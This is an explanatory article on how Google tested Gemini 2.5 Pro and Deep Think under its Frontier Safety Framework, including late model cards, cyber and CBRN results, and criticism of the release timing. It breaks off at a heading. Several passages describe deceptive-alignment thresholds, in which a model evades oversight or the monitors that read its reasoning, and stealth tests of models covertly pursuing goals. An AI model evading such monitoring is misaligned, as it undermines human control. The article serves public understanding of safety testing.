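# Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think: early-warning safety results, late model cards and the decisions to release

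## How Google tests its models for severe risks

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think are large language models from Google DeepMind. Google released 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and Deep Think, a variant that pursues several lines of reasoning in parallel before it answers, in August. Google tested both for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and reported the results in model cards, short public documents describing a model, its tests and its limits. According to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), 2.5 Pro reached only one early-warning threshold, for help with cyberattacks. Deep Think reached that threshold and the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) adds that the company could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical CBRN level itself. Neither model reached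 the levels for deceptive alignment, Google's term for the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control.

The tests follow the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of rules that Google DeepMind wrote for itself and first published in May 2024. Version 2, which the company announced on 4 February 2025 in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), applied to both releases. It has since issued versions 3.0 and 3.1. In the text of version 2, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google calls the rules exploratory and warns that its own adherence may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Much of the wording is also loose. For example, Google "may" test more often and "may" bring in outside evaluators.

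### Critical capability levels

The framework covers four domains of risk. CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, and machine learning research and development all involve people misusing the model. In the last of these, someone could use a model to speed up AI progress so much that powerful systems arrive or spread unsafely. The fourth domain is deceptive alignment, where the danger comes from the model itself.

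Within each domain, Google defines critical capability levels. To set them, it identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. Without safeguards, a model with those abilities could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google says it chose the levels conservatively, and concedes that it is unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. Version 2 has seven levels in total.

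| Domain | Critical level | What a model at this level could do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Uplift Level 1 | Significantly help a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols, and so substantially raise that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event | No generative AI |
| Cyber | Autonomy Level 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for instance by automating them | Not stated |
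| Cyber | Uplift Level 1 | Cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | AI tools of 2024 |
| Machine learning R&D | Uplift Level 1 | Substantially accelerate AI progress, for example twofold | The pace of 2020–2024 |
| Machine learning R&D | Autonomy Level 1 | Automate the whole of AI research and development at a competitive cost | Humans with AI tools |
| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out a significant loss of human control | No added safeguards |
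| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental Reasoning Level 2 | Do the same while monitors read its outputs, including its written reasoning | Monitoring in place |

Uplift means how much more a person can do with the model than without it, and what counts as uplift depends on the baseline in the last column. For CBRN weapons, Google compares the model with no generative AI at all, so help that an older chatbot would already have given still counts. For cyberattacks, it compares the model with the AI tools of 2024, so only the improvement since then counts.

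### Early-warning evaluations and the alert threshold

Google cannot test directly whether a model would enable a mass casualty event, so it tests for abilities that such an event would require. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced these "early warning evaluations" with the first version of the framework, and committed to running them often enough to get warning before a model reached a critical level. The CBRN tests are multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions that specialists grade. The cyber tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information. The machine learning test is a set of research engineering tasks that take a skilled person several hours. The tests for deceptive alignment require the model to act stealthily or to understand its own situation.

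The testers also give the model scaffolding, software that lets it plan, run commands and correct itself. People outside Google will build similar software, so testing the model without it would understate what they could do with the model.

Each critical level has an alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model may reach that level before Google next runs the tests. Setting the threshold therefore requires a forecast of how much models will improve between rounds of testing. For example, if the critical level were 100 on an invented scale and models gained at most 20 points between rounds, a threshold of 80 would be just low enough, because the successor to a model that scored 79 could reach at most 99 before the next round. If models improved faster or the rounds were further apart, the threshold would have to be lower. Google may test more often or move the threshold when the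 gap between it and the critical level looks too small.

A critical level describes an effect in the world, such as a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack, while a test counts solved exercises, so someone has to judge how the two relate. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family, Google explains that it set the alert for AI research above the score of human experts because the benchmark consists of short tasks with little context, on which the company expects AI systems to match people early. Google based Deep Think's CBRN alert mainly on an expert assessment and the model's general capabilities, and no single score was decisive.

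Reports can easily confuse an alert with a critical level. The Decoder, reporting on Deep Think's release, took the CBRN alert to mean that the model could provide enough technical knowledge to significantly aid low-resourced actors. That is close to the definition of the critical level, and Google had neither confirmed nor ruled out that the model had reached it.

### The assumption behind the buffer

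A buffer is useful only if a model's abilities don't jump past it between two rounds of testing. Google therefore relies on a premise it calls approximate continuity, which holds that general AI abilities improve without large, sudden jumps as computing power, data and research effort increase. Google DeepMind's researchers argue that such jumps have historically been rare in technologies that many people are working hard to improve. They also point out that average scores over broad collections of benchmarks are fairly predictable from the computing power used in training. Scores on single tasks do sometimes jump, but seldom from the level of guessing to above 90 per cent in one step. The harms that concern Google depend on complex plans, which require reliable performance.

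The premise is weaker than it sounds because it ties abilities to inputs, not to time. If a developer's computing power grows faster, or AI systems begin to speed up AI research, models could improve more in the same number of months. Someone outside the laboratory could also find a better way to prompt or equip a public model, raising its abilities after the tests are over. The researchers acknowledge both problems. Part of Google's response is to test outside the regular rounds whenever a model might show an exceptional increase in ability. Google tested Deep Think for this reason, and the model triggered a CBRN alert that 2.5 Pro, released about four months earlier, had not.

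The premise allows Google to skip tests. When it issued a revised 2.5 Pro in May 2025, it repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests, because the March version had already reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity. It reported no tests of the revised model for CBRN, machine learning research or deceptive alignment, and relied on the March version's results.

Google's documents differ on how much confidence those earlier results justify. In the 9 May version of the 2.5 Pro card, Google wrote that if a model stays below an alert threshold, it "can assume" that models developed before the next regular round of tests will not reach the critical level. In the technical report of 17 June, Google wrote that models are "unlikely" to reach it in that time. The May wording lets Google plan as if the critical level will not be reached, while the June wording allows for some chance that it will,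 which Google does not quantify. It would be wrong, however, to conclude from this difference that Google changed its mind.

The May card already uses "unlikely" in its findings on 2.5 Pro, and only its general rule is stated without qualification. The June wording fits the evidence better, because an assumption of smooth growth can only support a claim about what is likely.

### What happens after an alert

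An alert does not by itself stop a release. Google assesses how near the model is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed, and writes a response plan for one or more internal councils to approve. One of these is the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), the Google DeepMind body that also decides whether to release Gemini models. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may consist only of extra testing. Most plans focus on safeguards, and if the available safeguards may not be enough, Google may pause deployment or further development. For 2.5 Pro, the plan included more frequent cyber tests and faster work on safeguards.

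Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters of a trained model, because a thief could remove the protections that Google added. Google grades this security on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It recommends security level 2 for models that reach the CBRN capability level or either cyber level, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress, and level 4 for one that automates AI research. Google acknowledges that a leak of weights at the CBRN level could be highly damaging, but considers low-resourced actors unlikely to be able to steal them. This reasoning doesn't address the risk that a more capable thief passes the weights on.

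Other safeguards for the model in use are training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering, and detecting and responding to misuse. Google plans to address deceptive alignment with an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. Such a monitor is no longer enough at Instrumental Reasoning Level 2, and in version 2 Google promises only research for that level.

When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google must also produce a safety case, an assessable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an appropriate level. Staff develop, test and revise the safeguards. The framework's firmest rule is that the model can go into general availability only after the appropriate governance body has judged the safety case adequate for every critical level the model has reached. After release, Google updates the safety case when testers acting as attackers find new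 weaknesses.

This rule is narrow. A model that has triggered only an alert, as 2.5 Pro had, needs a response plan but no safety case. The rule also applies only at general availability, which means public deployment for production use without significant restrictions, so a preview can reach the public before then. Google had not determined whether Deep Think had reached the critical CBRN level, but it wrote a safety case anyway, and the RSC reviewed it before launch.

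Google handles all approvals internally. It aims to share information with government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Version 2 sets no deadline for publishing test results.

### Capability and propensity

An accountant who keeps a firm's books probably knows how to hide a theft in them. That knowledge is a capability, while propensity is whether she would steal without being told to. An employer could measure the capability by asking her to hide a sum and seeing whether the auditors find it. To learn about the propensity, the employer would have to leave her alone with the books and check them later.

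The framework's thresholds measure capability. In the stealth tests, Google gives the model a devious objective and checks whether it can achieve it without raising suspicion. Google doesn't give an opinion on how likely deceptive alignment is to arise, but wants a safety case that would hold "even if the model were trying" to undermine human control. The misuse tests also measure capability. Google ran them on Deep Think without the safeguards it later put in place, so the results show what the model knows rather than what it would tell a user.

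A low score is reassuring because a model that cannot undermine oversight is safe in this respect, whatever it tends to do. That holds only while the model lacks that ability, and a high score is not evidence of bad intent. Evidence on propensity came from an outside group that examined 2.5 Pro's "ability and propensity" to pursue misaligned goals covertly. But the group worked with the May preview, and Google notes that the external programme did not test the final model.

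### Documents, release labels and dates

Google revises its model cards as a model changes, so two people who cite "the 2.5 Pro card" may mean different versions. It also publishes a longer technical report, closer to an academic paper, for each model family. The first version of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, three weeks after the public began using 2.5 Pro and a week after Fortune (2025) reported that the card was missing. Google said in the card that it would publish the next technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available. The report came out in June, and Google posted it on a preprint server in July as *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

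Google labels a model "experimental" or "preview" while the public can use it but the company is still revising it. General availability marks the finished release. Version names give the month before the day, so 05-06 is the version of 6 May and 06-05 is the version of 5 June. Google called the March version "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" in the April model card and renamed it "Experimental (03-25)" in the May card.

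| Date in 2025 | Release or document |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25) |
| 2 April | A Google DeepMind spokesperson tells Fortune that a safety report and model cards are "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes the first 2.5 Pro model card |
| 6 May | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06) |
| 9 May | Google updates the 2.5 Pro model card to cover versions 03-25 and 05-06 |
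| 5 June | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (06-05) |
| 17 June | Gemini 2.5 Pro enters general availability; Google publishes the technical report |
| July | Google posts the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, on a preprint server |
| 1 August | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Deep Think; Google publishes its model card |

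## Gemini 2.5 Pro is released before its safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. Developers could try it in Google AI Studio, a website for building software with Google's models, and Gemini Advanced subscribers could select it in the Gemini app. The launch post, *Gemini 2.5*, compared the model with its rivals in mathematics, science and programming. It also reported that the model ranked first on LMArena, a leaderboard based on which answers people prefer, but it contained no safety results.

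Within days, by the start of April, Google had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, TIME reported in August 2025. Google said on X that it wanted to get the model "into more people's hands asap". The blogger thezvi noted in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* that Google had published no system card (another name for a model card) and that, despite the label, this was "a rather widespread release".

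### Google's first explanations

On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that a safety report was coming and that the company had tested the model before releasing it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) included the statement a week later. The spokesperson said the testing included "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". Google runs development evaluations during and after training. Staff outside the development team run assurance evaluations, which Google uses to decide whether to release a model.

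The spokesperson did not mention the tests for dangerous capabilities under the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google lists separately in its April model card. The spokesperson said "including", so the list may have been incomplete, but readers could not tell from it whether Google had checked the model for severe risks before hundreds of millions of people could use it.

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release, according to TIME. She said such releases were meant to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it. She also said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card with the results at the production launch.

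The label did come with some limits. In the launch post, Google promised paying customers higher rate limits later, which would let them send more requests in a given time. A low limit seriously hinders a company that wants to build a product on the model, but it does little to stop one person from asking for dangerous knowledge. The release was also no longer limited in the ordinary sense once every free user could open the model.

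Google's April model card covers "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview", but Google ran the card's benchmarks on the experimental version of 25 March. Only the name had changed, so Google could have published a card for the same system on launch day.

Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety later, but AI companies release their systems first and investigate and fix the problems afterwards. She blamed the pressure to be first and thought that safety standards were falling across the industry. If Google did test the model before release, that answers part of her criticism. But she also said that responsible research means being open about what a system can do. Google could answer this only with a promise, because outsiders could not judge tests whose results they had not seen.

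When Nolan and Kahn asked, Google's spokesperson also did not say whether the company had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute or the US AI Safety Institute, two government bodies that test AI models. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute. In August, it told TIME that the institute had received 2.5 Pro only after its public release.

### What the April card contained

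Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It had a cover and seven pages. Google described the model's inputs and outputs, its general design, the broad types of data used in training and the chips it was trained on. A page-long table compared the model with five rivals on many of its twelve performance benchmarks. A five-row table gave the numerical safety results.

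Those five scores came from automated tests, and Google reported them only as changes from the scores of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model two generations older. Google then revised the tests and in May published new scores for the same Gemini 2.5 Pro model, again relative to 1.5 Pro.

| Automated test | Change in the April card (percentage points) | Change in the May card (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
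| Violations of content policy in text answers | −3.6 | −7.0 |
| Violations across several languages | −2.1 | −2.14 |
| Violations in answers about images | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 |
| Following instructions while staying safe | +12.6 | +4.3 |

A minus sign in the first three rows means fewer violations and a plus sign in the last two means an improvement, so both cards show improvements in every row. But from the April card to the May card, the gain on images shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8 and the gain in following instructions fell by about two thirds, although the model was the same. Google warned in the May card that its results were not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. The size of the April improvements evidently depended a good deal on how Google had built the tests.

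Readers could have learned little from even a stable score of this kind, because Google left out the underlying rates. In a hypothetical example, a fall of 3.6 points could mean that violations dropped from 20 per cent of answers to 16.4 per cent, or from 4 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Both models would have the same entry in the table, even though the second would be far safer.

The tests also check only whether a model's answers follow Google's content policies on topics such as hate speech, sexual material, harassment and dangerous advice. A model can do well on these tests and still have the knowledge or skill to help a determined attacker. The framework's tests are meant to measure that ability, and the April card had no results from them.

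The rest of the safety section had no figures. Google wrote that specialist teams had carried out red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but did not say what they found. It said the assurance evaluations showed "low violation rates", and that the model's main safety limitations were that it sometimes refused harmless requests and could sound "preachy". It did not mention outside testers. On the release decision, Google wrote that its Responsibility and Safety Council had reviewed data from the assurance evaluations, but did not say that the council had seen any results on dangerous capabilities.

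At the front of the card, Google promised further reports on dangerous-capability evaluations at regular intervals, including one "coming soon".

### Whether the card mentioned the Frontier Safety Framework

Two days later, Gülen (2025) reported in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, on the technology site Dataconomy, that experts were disappointed because the document did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. But a copy of the April card on rivista.ai, whose cover is dated 16 April, does name the framework. Its list of the types of evaluation Google had carried out includes "Frontier Safety Framework evaluations", followed by a link to the framework's second version.

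The copy is a repost, and Google's own file changed. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline of the release by the campaign group PauseAI, links to archived captures of the card from 17 April and 2 May. Both captures have the same Google web address, so anyone who followed an old link after the update would have reached a different document. Google may have added the line about the framework shortly after publication without changing the date. More probably, the critics overlooked one item in a long list, or they meant that the card contained nothing of substance about the framework and journalists repeated the point less precisely.

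The critics were right on the substance. In the card, Google named no critical capability level, did not mention alert thresholds and gave no result for any of the four risk domains. A reader who found the line could learn only that Google counted such evaluations among its work on the model.

Gülen also mistakes the card for the technical report, which Google did not publish until June. This affects how to judge the criticism, because Google had never presented the card as its full account. But Google had released the model without either document.

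### What the critics concluded

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the model card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he saw two possible explanations for the missing results. Google might have released the model before finishing its safety tests, and might still not have finished them. Or it might have finished them but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users.

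Either Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before it had finished testing the model's risks, or it had finished the tests and withheld the results from the people who might have to deal with those risks.

Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), criticised Google's seven-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As Gülen paraphrases him, the card had so little information, and came so long after the launch, that nobody could verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments on safety and security. IAPS's *Google’s latest AI model report lacks key safety details, experts say* confirms that he spoke to TechCrunch about the card.

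According to Gülen, Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, pointed out that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model announced that February. By the time of the April card, then, the public had gone about ten months without new results, and Google had released the Gemini 2.0 models in between. Google wrote in the later version of the card that its evaluations of those models had given it confidence about 2.5. If Woodside was right about the date, Google had tested the 2.0 models but had not published the results.

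Google had announced Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, the week before, also without a report. A spokesperson said a report for Flash was "coming soon", and Woodside hoped this meant Google would publish safety results more often, including for models it had not yet released to the public.

A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion that the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate", and said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", when the finished 2.5 models became available. Bankston worried that one report per family might leave out models adapted for a special purpose, such as programming or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the models they came from. Google partly eased that worry in May, when it released a revised version of 2.5 Pro and added results for it to the model card within three days, although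 it had repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI had also published safety information late. Its safety report for the Deep Research tool came out 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's, and it declined to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. But OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, the day Google published its card, and had published a safety report on them by the following day. A developer under the same competitive pressure could evidently have a report ready around the time of release.

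### Had Google finished its tests?

On 28 April, according to both TIME and PauseAI, Google replaced the card with a 17-page version that included the frontier safety results. This was 34 days after the release, 12 days after the first card and seven weeks before general availability. The timing counts against Bankston's idea that Google would hold the results until the full release. Google may have had such a policy and dropped it under criticism, but it had already promised in the first card that a dangerous-capability report was "coming soon".

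It is less clear whether the tests were complete in March. In the April card, Google wrote that it had run a range of evaluations "prior to release", and it listed the framework's evaluations among them. Taken at face value, this means Google tested for dangerous capabilities before it released the model, but the card covers the "Preview", so "release" could mean the relabelled April version rather than the March launch.

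In the 9 May version, Google dropped the words "prior to release" from that passage. It also removed the framework from the list and wrote separately that it performs testing under the framework's guidelines. With the new wording, Google no longer claims to have finished the frontier tests before anyone could use the model, and neither card gives the dates of those tests. The reason for the change may be trivial, since the card now covered two versions of the model with different histories.

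Google may also have released 2.5 Pro before finishing its tests of the model, a possibility Bankston did not raise. Google wrote in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Given the framework's safety buffer, it could have considered such a release consistent with its rules. This would fit all of its public statements, including the spokesperson's, which mentioned only development and assurance evaluations. It would also mean that Google relied on a forecast about 2.5 Pro, when most readers would have assumed it had finished testing the model. This possibility is inferred from Google's wording, and Google may well have had the results by 25 March.

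### What the public could know, and when

Google's 28 April update gave outsiders far more information than the first model card. It almost certainly included the finding that 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, because the 9 May version contains that finding and separately marks its updates for the 6 May model. Google also disclosed for the first time in the April update that outside testers had examined the model, but did not name them.

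The 9 May version of the card included corrections as well as additions. Google recalculated its machine learning research results using the method of METR, the research organisation behind the benchmark, and replaced its deceptive alignment results with ones from newer versions of the tests. Figures for those two domains copied from the card at the end of April may therefore differ from those in later versions.

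Google made the model generally available on 17 June, according to Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and published the technical report the same day. The model had by then been in public use for twelve weeks. On 27 June Google updated the model card again. The new version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Model Card* (2025), was no longer labelled a preview and referred readers to the technical report for more detail.

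| Date in 2025 | What the public could learn | What it still could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Benchmark scores and who could use the model | Whether Google had run any safety tests |
| 3 April | Google's word that it had run safety tests | The results of any of them |
| 16 April | Changes in content-safety scores since Gemini 1.5 Pro | Whether the model had reached an alert threshold |
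| 28 April | Results in all four risk domains, including the cyber alert | Who the outside testers were |
| 9 May | Some cyber results for the version of 6 May, and corrected figures for the March version | How the version of 6 May would do in the other three domains |
| 17 June | The technical report on the whole model family | Whether any government had tested the model |

The delay probably did little direct harm, since Google found that 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical level. But for almost five weeks, network defenders had no way of knowing that a publicly available model had improved enough at hacking for Google to speed up its own safeguards, and they would have been just as uninformed if the results had been worse.

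## Gemini 2.5 Pro's test results and the cybersecurity alert

Google found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below every critical capability level but crossed one alert threshold, for Cyber Uplift Level 1. The evidence for CBRN weapons is mostly the judgement of experts who read the model's answers. For cyberattacks it is the number of exercises the model solved, and for AI research it is the model's score relative to human-written solutions. Google does not say exactly what result triggers an alert in any of these domains, so outsiders have to work out from the tests how close the model came.

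### CBRN: better answers but no alert

Google tested the March version on multiple-choice questions from three outside benchmarks, which cover virology, practical laboratory biology, and biological and chemical knowledge related to weapons. Google ran each benchmark 100 times with the answers shuffled, because a model's choices vary between runs and can depend on the order of the answers. On all three benchmarks, 2.5 Pro scored higher than the best earlier Gemini model by a statistically significant margin.

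Google regards the knowledge in these questions as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. A model that fails them is therefore probably not dangerous, but passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. As each generation scores higher, Google gets less reassurance from the questions and has to rely more on experts.

Those experts graded written answers to open-ended questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. A layperson might ask some of the questions, while only someone with a PhD and years of experience could ask or answer others. Each question covered one step of a longer path to harm, and the scenarios varied the kind of attacker, the equipment and the intended damage. The experts judged whether each answer was accurate and complete, and whether someone could act on it. Google ran no open-ended tests on chemistry and left that subject to outside groups.

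Given the same prompts, 2.5 Pro often gave more detailed and accurate answers than earlier models, and in some areas the answers were precise enough that a person might have been able to act on them. But the model did not "consistently or completely" help with the bottlenecks, the difficult stages an attacker must get through for the plan to work. Google concluded that the model gave "incremental uplift" over searching open sources, mainly by gathering scattered procedures and filling gaps in them. That fell short of the significant help the critical level requires.

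The argument from bottlenecks is sound if amateurs almost always fail at a few stages and the model does not change that. Help with the easier stages then saves time without making success much more likely. The argument is weaker if the difficulty is spread across the stages. Suppose a person has a 50 per cent chance of passing each of five stages, and so succeeds overall about 3 per cent of the time. If help raises the chance at every stage to 60 per cent, the person succeeds about 8 per cent of the time, which more than doubles the risk. Google wrote that 2.5 Pro potentially lowered barriers at multiple stages of certain paths. It published no estimate for this model of how much an attacker's overall chances would rise, so readers have to trust the experts' view that the combined effect was small.

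Google also noted that people could already have obtained many of the same answers from Gemini 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. That is a reason to think releasing 2.5 Pro added little danger, but it is irrelevant to whether the model had reached the critical level. The framework compares what people can do with a model to what they could do without generative AI.

Google reported that the March version had not reached the CBRN alert threshold either.

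### Two sets of hacking tests

Google tested the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks with an older suite of capture-the-flag exercises and a new benchmark. The older suite has 76 easy challenges from the public collection InterCode-CTF, 13 medium ones that Google wrote and 13 hard ones from Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. The March version solved 75 of the easy challenges, 10 of the medium and 1 of the hard. Google uses this suite only to rule out Cyber Autonomy Level 1, reasoning that a model that fails the exercises cannot carry out whole attacks by itself. The suite cannot rule out Cyber Uplift Level 1, because a model could still greatly speed up a human attacker at stages that the exercises leave out.

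The easy challenges had become much less useful as a measure of ability before Google tested 2.5 Pro. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) reports that agents with straightforward prompting and design solved 95 per cent of InterCode-CTF, compared with 29 per cent in an earlier Google DeepMind study. Much of that gap reflects how hard the testers tried to draw out the models' abilities. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did significantly better in Google's later tests than in its original report, probably because of further training and better scaffolding.

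By June, Google considered the easy and medium challenges too easy, and the Hack The Box challenges too difficult, to show much about progress. According to its technical report, 2.5 Pro solved 74 easy challenges, 11 medium challenges and 1 Hack The Box challenge. Google later reported that Deep Think solved 73, 13 and 3 respectively, making it the first Gemini model to solve all the medium challenges.

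Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) describe the work behind the new benchmark in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack, such as phishing and malware. They then used incident data and expert interviews to identify the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers, and took 50 challenges related to those stages from the security company Pattern Labs. The challenges are not public, so a model is less likely to have seen the solutions during training.

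Rodriguez and colleagues argue that cost keeps many people from attempting sophisticated attacks, since finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months. If AI made the expensive stages of an attack cheap, more people could attack more targets. The researchers therefore wanted to measure how much a model lowers the cost of each stage, and proposed combining the results into a single score. The score would correspond closely to Cyber Uplift Level 1, which Google defines as a tenfold fall in cost.

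For 2.5 Pro, however, Google reported only how many challenges the model solved. It treats that number as a proxy for how much the model could reduce an attacker's costs, since automating even part of the key skills (reconnaissance, developing tools, using them and staying hidden) could save resources. Google has not published a way to convert solved challenges into a cost reduction, so nobody outside the company can tell whether solving half of the hard challenges means a twofold saving or an eightfold one.

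The benchmark has 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard challenges, which Google places at the level of a college student, a graduate student and an experienced security professional, respectively. The original set of 50 also included two trivial exercises that only check whether a model can follow instructions. The first row of the table comes from Rodriguez and colleagues, and the others come from Google's May card, its June technical report and the Deep Think card.

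| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Attempts at each challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 4/8 | 4/28 | 1/12 | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | 6/8 | 11/28 | 4/12 | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, version of 6 May | 5/8 | 13/28 | 4/12 | Not stated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the June report | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 | 30 to 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, revised challenges | 6/8 | 17/28 | 4/12 | 50 for hard, 32 to 46 for the rest |

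The March version of 2.5 Pro solved 21 of the 48 challenges, a large increase from 2.0 Flash's 9. Part of the difference comes from model size, because Flash models are the smaller and cheaper members of each Gemini family. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2.0 Flash often failed because it made simple errors in typed commands or kept trying small variations on a generic strategy. It succeeded most often at staying hidden (40 per cent) and least often at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6 per cent). Google did not break down 2.5 Pro's scores by skill in the same way, so readers cannot tell whether it improved at the skills attackers find hardest.

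### How the number of attempts changes the score

Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, so the score depends on how many attempts the testers allow. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A 2 per cent chance per attempt becomes 18 per cent over 10 attempts, 45 per cent over 30 and 64 per cent over 50.

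Suppose testers give this model twelve hard challenges, and each try has a 2 per cent chance of success. With 10 tries per challenge, the model will solve about two of the twelve on average, and with 50 tries about eight. A reader who saw only the scores would think they came from two very different models.

In the June report, Google gave 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and the other models 10 to 30, so some of the apparent progress from Gemini 2.0 to 2.5 comes from the extra attempts. Google didn't publish success rates per attempt, so the size of this effect is unknown. It should be small for challenges a model solves often, since a 30 per cent chance per attempt gives a 97 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The effect is greatest for challenges a model rarely solves, which probably include many of the hard ones. Google also left five challenges out of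 the results for 2.0 Pro and warned that those results were not directly comparable.

The rise from 4 hard challenges solved in the May card to 6 in the June report is difficult to interpret because Google did not give the number of attempts in May. Chance also matters with only twelve challenges. In the invented case above, two runs of the same model with 50 attempts each would differ by two or more solved challenges about half the time.

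Deep Think's score of 4 out of 12 isn't directly comparable with 2.5 Pro's 6, because Google had changed the benchmark. It made a few challenges more realistic and therefore harder, and older models did worse on them. Google reports that Deep Think beats 2.5 Pro on the revised challenges. It gave each of two 2.5 Pro versions 50 attempts, about as many as Deep Think had, which makes this comparison fairer than the earlier one between Gemini 2.0 and 2.5.

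Other developers avoid the problem by reporting the chance of success within a fixed number of attempts. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download, reports "pass@12", the chance that at least one of twelve attempts succeeds, estimated from 16 runs of each exercise. The model in the invented case would score 22 per cent on this measure regardless of the number of runs, although more runs would make the estimate more precise.

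Google's rule of counting a single success in many attempts is a reasonable way to look for the most a model can do, because an attacker can also run a model many times and keep whatever works. But the rule can also overstate how useful the model would be in an attack, because a failed attempt has no consequences in a test but may alert the defenders on a real network.

### What the cyber alert set off

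In the May card, Google said that passing the alert threshold meant that revisions "in the next few months" could produce a model at the critical level. It judged that 2.5 Pro itself was still limited because it failed most of the hard challenges, which Google considers representative of real attacks. In June, after the model had solved half of the hard challenges, Google wrote that it struggled with "many" of them and called its aptitude "surprisingly high". Google still concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

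That conclusion depends on expert judgment as well as scores. In the Deep Think card, Google explains that cybersecurity experts review both the benchmark results and records of individual attempts before they decide whether a model has reached a critical level. This is sensible, because the records can show how close a model came to succeeding. It also means that an outsider could not reproduce the decision from the full table of scores.

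The alert led Google to test its models' cyber abilities more often and to speed up its work on safeguards. Google repeated the new benchmark on the 6 May version, which performed about as well as the March version, and reported in June that no model had reached the critical level in the additional tests. It did not describe the safeguards in the May card or the June report, and wrote in both that it was still "putting in place" its response plan. In August, it reported that it had deployed safeguards against cyber misuse, again without describing them.

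The alert did not interrupt the release. The public was already using the March version when Google disclosed the result, and Google then released two more previews and made the model generally available in June. The framework permits this because a pause is only one option for a response plan. Google has not said whether it considered pausing.

Google had some grounds for continuing. 2.5 Pro still could not reliably help an attacker with half or more of the hard challenges, and the same abilities are useful to people who defend networks. Google argues in its framework that better defences may offset some of the harm from AI-assisted attacks. However, defenders need time to adopt new tools, and the alert was a forecast that the critical level might be only months away. Whether it was safe to continue therefore depended on how quickly Google could have safeguards ready. Google disclosed less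 about this than about any other part of its response plan.

Google's models did not reach the critical level as soon as Google had thought possible. Google published the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*. That model reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to a passage quoted on ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

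### AI research and RE-Bench

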